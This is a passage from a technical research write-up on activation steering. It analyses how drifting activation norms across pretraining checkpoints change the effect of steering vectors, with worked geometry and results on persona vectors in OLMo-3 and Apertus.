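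Probes for personal information failed most often, and Duan suggests this is because such fine detail lies in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily displace. That would tie the failure to the spectrum, but it is a conjecture, and Duan calls the study "behavioral, not mechanistic". The finding in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that repair needs a non-orthogonal change in a few dozen directions is also compatible with a changing spectrum or growing outliers, but it doesn't identify the directions.

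None of these studies reports what happens to a frozen probe after removing outlier dimensions or scaling activations to a common length, or as RankMe changes. Updates to finished models are also a poor way to study the effect of outliers, because the outliers have usually formed by then. In Pythia-12B, 25 of the final 36 outlier dimensions were still ordinary coordinates at step 4,000. Testing a frozen probe from that step on the final model, with and without restoring those 25 coordinates to their step-4,000 mean and spread, would measure their effect directly.

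## Why a fixed steering strength changes its effect

A steering vector computed at an earlier checkpoint keeps the same length, but the activations it is added to may become longer or shorter with further training. Its effect can therefore change even if its direction still matches the concept.

### The turn that a vector produces

Suppose a steering vector $v$ of length 10 is at right angles to an activation $h$. The sum $h+v$ is then the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides have lengths $\lVert h\rVert$ and 10, so steering turns the activation by an angle $\theta$ with

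$$\tan\theta = \frac{10}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

| Activation norm | Relative strength | Turn | New norm | Component along $v$ after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 51° | 12.8 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 27° | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 7° | 80.6 | 0.12 |

A block that normalises its input rescales the steered activation before reading it. If the block reads along the direction of $v$, the signal is more than six times as strong at norm 8 as at norm 80, although the added vector is the same.

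Real activations are rarely exactly perpendicular to $v$, but this makes little difference here. An activation of norm 20 turns by 24 degrees if its cosine with $v$ is 0.2 before steering, and by 29 degrees if it is −0.2.

For a uniform change of scale, we can work out the effect exactly. In a model that normalises every input, multiplying all the writing weights by $c$ makes the activations $c$ times as long and, as shown earlier, leaves the predictions unchanged. Now add $v$ at some layer of the rescaled model:

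$$c\,h + v = c\left(h + \frac{v}{c}\right).$$

The common factor $c$ does not affect the later layers, so adding $v$ to the rescaled model has the same effect as adding $v/c$ to the original. Two models with identical outputs can therefore need very different steering strengths to produce the same effect.

Activation norms drift during pretraining. If they fall fourfold, as they seem to have done in OLMo-2 1B, a fixed steering vector with a relative strength of 0.25 ends up at 1, and turns activations by 45 degrees instead of 14.

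This problem affects steering vectors carried over from another checkpoint. If a researcher instead recomputes the difference of means at each checkpoint without rescaling it, a uniform change of scale multiplies the vector and the activations by the same factor, so steering rotates the activations by the same angle.

### Separating the angle from the length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven fully trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

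They first trained three linear probes for each concept, one on the raw activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the activation norm alone. For the sentiment of film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three probes reached 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% accuracy. The pattern was the same for the other models and concepts. So within a model, the direction of an activation carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

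Aparin and Gaintseva next steered activations to a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the concept direction $v$ and varied the length separately. For an activation at right angles to $v$, reaching $\gamma = 0.7$ by addition takes a relative strength of 0.98 and makes the activation 1.4 times as long. With the cosine fixed at 0.7, they compared activations of the original length with activations 1.2 times as long. The effect on the target behaviour differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. But perplexity on ordinary text, which strong steering had raised a great deal, was about 1.8 times lower with the longer activations.

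So the angle determines how strongly the concept shows up in the output, and the length affects how well the model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. A more specific possibility is that later blocks overwrite more of the context. Turning an activation to $\gamma = 0.7$ at constant length shrinks its original component to 71% of its former length, and later blocks then add vectors of the usual size to this smaller remainder.

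However, another of their comparisons shows almost no effect of length. They added the same vector to every token's activation, then either left the result alone or scaled it back to the activation's original length. The two versions had similar perplexity and similar effects on behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since here too the steered activations differ only in length. The evidence that angle matters is stronger than the evidence that length does.

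### Why more steering can have less effect

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves, for a simplified language model, that the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength grows. Because the effect doesn't grow steadily with strength, drift in activation norms can do more than make steering somewhat weaker or stronger.

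In their model, the score of token $k$ is the dot product of its vector $w_k$ with the activation. Adding $\alpha v$ raises this score by $\alpha s_k$, where $s_k = w_k\cdot v$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{dp_k}{d\alpha} = p_k\,(s_k - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_j p_j s_j .$$

As $\alpha$ increases, token $k$ becomes more probable as long as $s_k$ exceeds the average $\bar s$. The average also rises with $\alpha$, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a large $s_k$. Once $\bar s$ passes $s_k$, token $k$ loses probability, so only the tokens with the largest $s_k$ keep gaining.

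For example, suppose three tokens have $s = 2$, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. The middle token's probability peaks at 32% when $\alpha = 2.25$. If activation norms then halve, the effective strength doubles and the probability drops back to 9%. If the norms double, it drops to 22%. A strength tuned to the peak at one checkpoint therefore produces a lower probability if the norms either grow or shrink.

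Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that the peak's position depends on the context. Their simplified model has no normalisation, but tests on eleven real language models supported its predictions.

Steering strength can change the kind of behaviour as well as its amount. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions (features) chosen from many thousands. One feature was active when the model said that, as an AI, it had no feelings or preferences. Subtracting 200 times this direction lowered the share of answers with such denials from 97% to 61%, and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was as coherent as usual. Subtracting 400 times the direction reduced the variety of words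 to about a third of normal. If a later checkpoint had activations half as long, a coefficient of −200 would act roughly like −400, and would degrade the text instead of changing its voice coherently.

### Raw scales and relative strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three models and had to choose a different range of coefficients for each, because the models' typical activation norms differed by a factor of up to 45. The last column of the table shows how far adding a vector of length 10 would turn an activation of average norm.

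| Model | Mean activation norm | Largest standard coefficient | As relative strength | Turn from a vector of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.4° |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 0.7° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 16° |

The largest of the three models has by far the smallest activation norm, so model size doesn't predict it. A coefficient that steers the Llama model noticeably would do almost nothing to the other two.

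Raw coefficients can also create false trends. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, added a difference-of-means vector to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same layer depth and coefficient for each. The effect grew steadily with model size, but this doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the length of the added vector varied irregularly across models, between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm.

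They then expressed the strength as a fraction of the activation norm, and chose the layer and fraction for each model using concepts they left out of the final measurement. Steering worked at every size. The remaining trend was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so it could well be zero. Correcting how they measured the effect also removed the false trend, even with raw coefficients, so the units weren't its only cause. Similarly, a concept could seem to become easier to steer over a series of pretraining checkpoints when the activations were just getting shorter.

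*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also reports steering strength relative to the activation norm, because the raw scale changes with depth and architecture. Researchers differ in which tokens they average the norm over, so the same relative strength can correspond to very different raw strengths.

In the Qwen model above, the mean activation norm of 1,577 covers all positions of the prompt, while the tokens that the model generates average only about 840. The prompt average is probably high because it includes a token with massive activations. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the activation would turn an activation of the average prompt norm by 32 degrees, but a typical generated one by 50. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a cosine of 0.64 between steered and unsteered activations, which is also an angle of 50 degrees.

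Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the norm varies between tokens at three quarters of the models' depth, and their results support this explanation. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over ten text collections.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
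| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the large variation over all prompt tokens comes mainly from the first token. Leaving that token out, or measuring only the last token of each prompt, gives a much more stable scale.

The base Llama model stands out because its activation norms vary widely even among generated tokens. Pretraining checkpoints are also base models, so their norms may vary in the same way. Suppose a researcher measures a mean norm of 20 at the last prompt token and adds a vector of length 10 to every generated token, for a nominal relative strength of 0.5. An activation with a norm of 8 would turn by 51 degrees, while one with a norm of 80 would turn by 7 degrees.

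One remedy, used in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), is to scale the added vector by the norm of each steered token's activation. A relative strength of 0.5 then turns any activation perpendicular to the vector by 27 degrees. But for a first token whose activation has norm 1,500, this rule would add a vector of length 750, whereas a vector of length 10 would turn the activation by less than half a degree. Steering only the generated tokens avoids this problem.

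### Persona vectors across pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most direct test of steering vectors across pretraining checkpoints. They studied four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and at 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, from 210 billion to 15 trillion.

A pretraining checkpoint hasn't learned to follow instructions, so a prompt can't just tell it to be evil. Instead, each prompt described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then gave the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", for the model to continue. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and only continuations that scored above 50 on both counted. The persona vector is the mean activation over continuations with the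 persona minus the mean over those with its opposite.

To steer a model, they added

$$h \;\to\; h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean norm of the last prompt token's activation in the model they were steering, and $c$ is the relative strength. Scaling by $\mu$ was meant to make the same $c$ comparable across checkpoints, whose norms varied most early in OLMo-3's training. They kept $c$ at 0.5 for three of the personas in OLMo-3 and at 0.3 for humour. The test was how much steering raised the persona's score on 20 neutral situations, with ten continuations each.

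In OLMo-3, persona vectors worked from about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent, or expressed the persona too rarely, to compute a vector from, so the representation may have existed earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, while the humour vector still had little effect at the end of pretraining. In Apertus, vectors already worked at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

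An arbitrary vector might also change the model's behaviour at a relative strength of 0.5. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at five OLMo-3 checkpoints with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors computed from the same continuations after randomly flipping each one's label. Neither kind raised the persona scores much, and the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect. Some control vectors lowered sycophancy, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points.

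Even vectors from the earliest checkpoints steered the final base model and the post-trained models, although in OLMo-3 their cosine similarity with the final persona vector was only about 0.3. This similarity rose steadily over pretraining, with the largest changes early on, and later vectors generally had a stronger effect on the post-trained model.

An early vector whose cosine with the final vector is 0.3 can still work for several possible reasons. The simplest is that 0.3 is a substantial overlap, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. With $c = 0.5$, the early vector pushes activations along the final direction as much as the final vector would with $c = 0.15$. If the rest of the early vector did as little as the random vectors, the early vector at 0.5 should have the same effect as the final vector at 0.15. Nobody seems to have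 made this comparison, which would take little compute.

Few early continuations passed the filter, so the early vector may also be a noisy estimate, and the underlying direction may have changed less than the cosine suggests. Another possibility is that more than one direction produces the persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed evil vectors for the finished base model from character descriptions, from dialogues and from short stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, but each raised the evil score by about 10 to 13 points on average.

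The transfer tests keep the direction of an early vector but set its length from the activation norm of the model being steered. Like the earlier result with a truthfulness vector from halfway through pretraining, they are evidence that the direction lasts. They don't compare relative strength with a fixed raw length, so the argument that a fixed length would have done worse depends on the measured changes in norm and the geometry above.

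### Where relative strength still needs retuning

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' settings show that a fixed $c$ is only partly comparable when vectors move between base models or from a base model to a post-trained one, although they write that it remains comparable.

| Model | Persona | $c$ at pretraining checkpoints | $c$ in the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Evil | 0.5 | 0.55 |
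| Apertus-8B | Evil | 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens, then 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Apertus-8B | Sycophantic | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Apertus-8B | Impolite | 0.15 | 0.7 |

In the early Apertus checkpoints, the evil vector made the text incoherent at $c = 0.5$, so the steering strength was 0.2 there and 0.5 later. These strengths rotate an activation orthogonal to the vector by 11 and 27 degrees, respectively. Because the curve of evil steering across Apertus's pretraining combines measurements at two strengths, its rise or fall can't be attributed to changes in the model alone.

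In post-trained Apertus, the impolite persona needed almost five times the steering strength it needed during pretraining. Post-training may have made the model more resistant to rudeness, which would be a change in behaviour rather than a fault in the unit of strength. But a researcher who had kept $c = 0.15$ might have concluded that the impolite direction had stopped working.

One reason for such failures is that the activation norm doesn't measure how far apart the two groups of texts are. Suppose activations have a norm of 40 at two checkpoints, but the difference between the group means has length 4 at the first and 10 at the second. A relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 20 at both, which is five times the distance between the groups at the first checkpoint but only twice that at the second. If evil and harmless texts were closer together early in Apertus's training, relative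 to the norm, the same $c$ would have pushed activations much further beyond their usual range. Moskvoretskii and colleagues discard the length of the difference vector before steering, so their results don't test this explanation.

Later layers may also react more strongly to some directions than to others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared perturbations of Qwen3-1.7B that made activations about 1.5 times as long and left them with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals. Suppressing three features together led the model to fill recipes and tyre instructions with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The random directions did other damage, but the difference shows that equal changes in angle and length don't guarantee equal effects.

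The best relative strength also differs between models. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the fraction of the norm increases, and that it peaks at different fractions in different models. They warn that scaling by the norm "does not guarantee equal functional dose across models". Even within one model, a strength chosen on one set of questions can fail on another. Raj chose strengths that lowered a model's scores by at most 1 percentage point on three benchmarks, then tested them on new questions. Only 37.5% of them still changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

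Relative strength therefore corrects for changes in overall scale, and a researcher still has to test several strengths at each new checkpoint.

### When one coordinate inflates the norm

Relative strength can also fail because a single coordinate dominates the norm. Suppose all the ordinary coordinates of an activation together have norm 20, which we can call the bulk. A relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 10, half the size of the bulk. Now suppose one coordinate grows to 60 while the bulk stays the same. The norm becomes

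$$\sqrt{20^2 + 60^2} \approx 63 .$$

A relative strength of 0.5 now adds a vector of length 31.6, about 1.6 times the length of the bulk. If the vector has no component on the large coordinate, it still turns the whole activation by 27 degrees, but it turns the bulk by 58 degrees.

A later layer could respond to the turn of the whole activation or to the turn of the bulk. Normalisation divides by the length of the whole activation, so the table gives the size of each part after scaling the steered activation to length 1.

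| Case | Large coordinate | Bulk | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large coordinate, vector of length 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Coordinate of 60, vector of length 31.6 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Coordinate of 60, vector of length 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Scaling the steering vector by the whole norm keeps the steering component at 0.45, which would be right if the weights of later layers had stayed the same while the coordinate grew. Scaling it by the bulk keeps it at half the size of the bulk, which would be right if later layers had adjusted to the smaller bulk.

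In a trained model, the later layers probably adjust to the smaller bulk. The large coordinate grows over thousands of steps, and during that time these layers must still extract useful information from the bulk as normalisation shrinks it to about a third of its former size. They can do this by increasing their weights on it. The learned gains can also suppress the large coordinate itself, as in the model where an outlier's gain had fallen to 0.004. Such a layer takes its input almost entirely from the bulk and applies larger weights to it, so a vector 1.6 times the size of the bulk is a much larger perturbation than a vector half the size of the bulk.

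The whole norm would matter more if later layers used the large coordinate directly. They do use massive activations at the first token, which help produce attention sinks. But people usually steer generated tokens, where an inflated norm is more likely to come from outlier dimensions.

The steering vector may also have a large component on the outlier coordinate, particularly if it is a difference of means and the coordinate varies a lot. If a steering vector of length 1 has a component of 0.8 on that coordinate and a component of length 0.6 on the others, a relative strength of 0.5 in the example adds about 25 to the outlier coordinate and a vector of length 19 to the bulk. The overdose is then smaller, at 0.95 times the length of the bulk, but most of the added length goes into a coordinate that later layers may ignore.

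None of the steering studies above compares the two scales, but a series of checkpoints would allow the comparison. In Pythia-12B, most of the last layer's outlier dimensions form between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A researcher could steer that layer at several checkpoints in this period and find which strength has the largest effect at each one. If later layers respond to the bulk, the best strength should stay roughly constant as a fraction of the bulk norm, even as the whole norm rises. The same test at a middle layer of Apertus might explain why its early checkpoints tolerated so much less steering towards evil.
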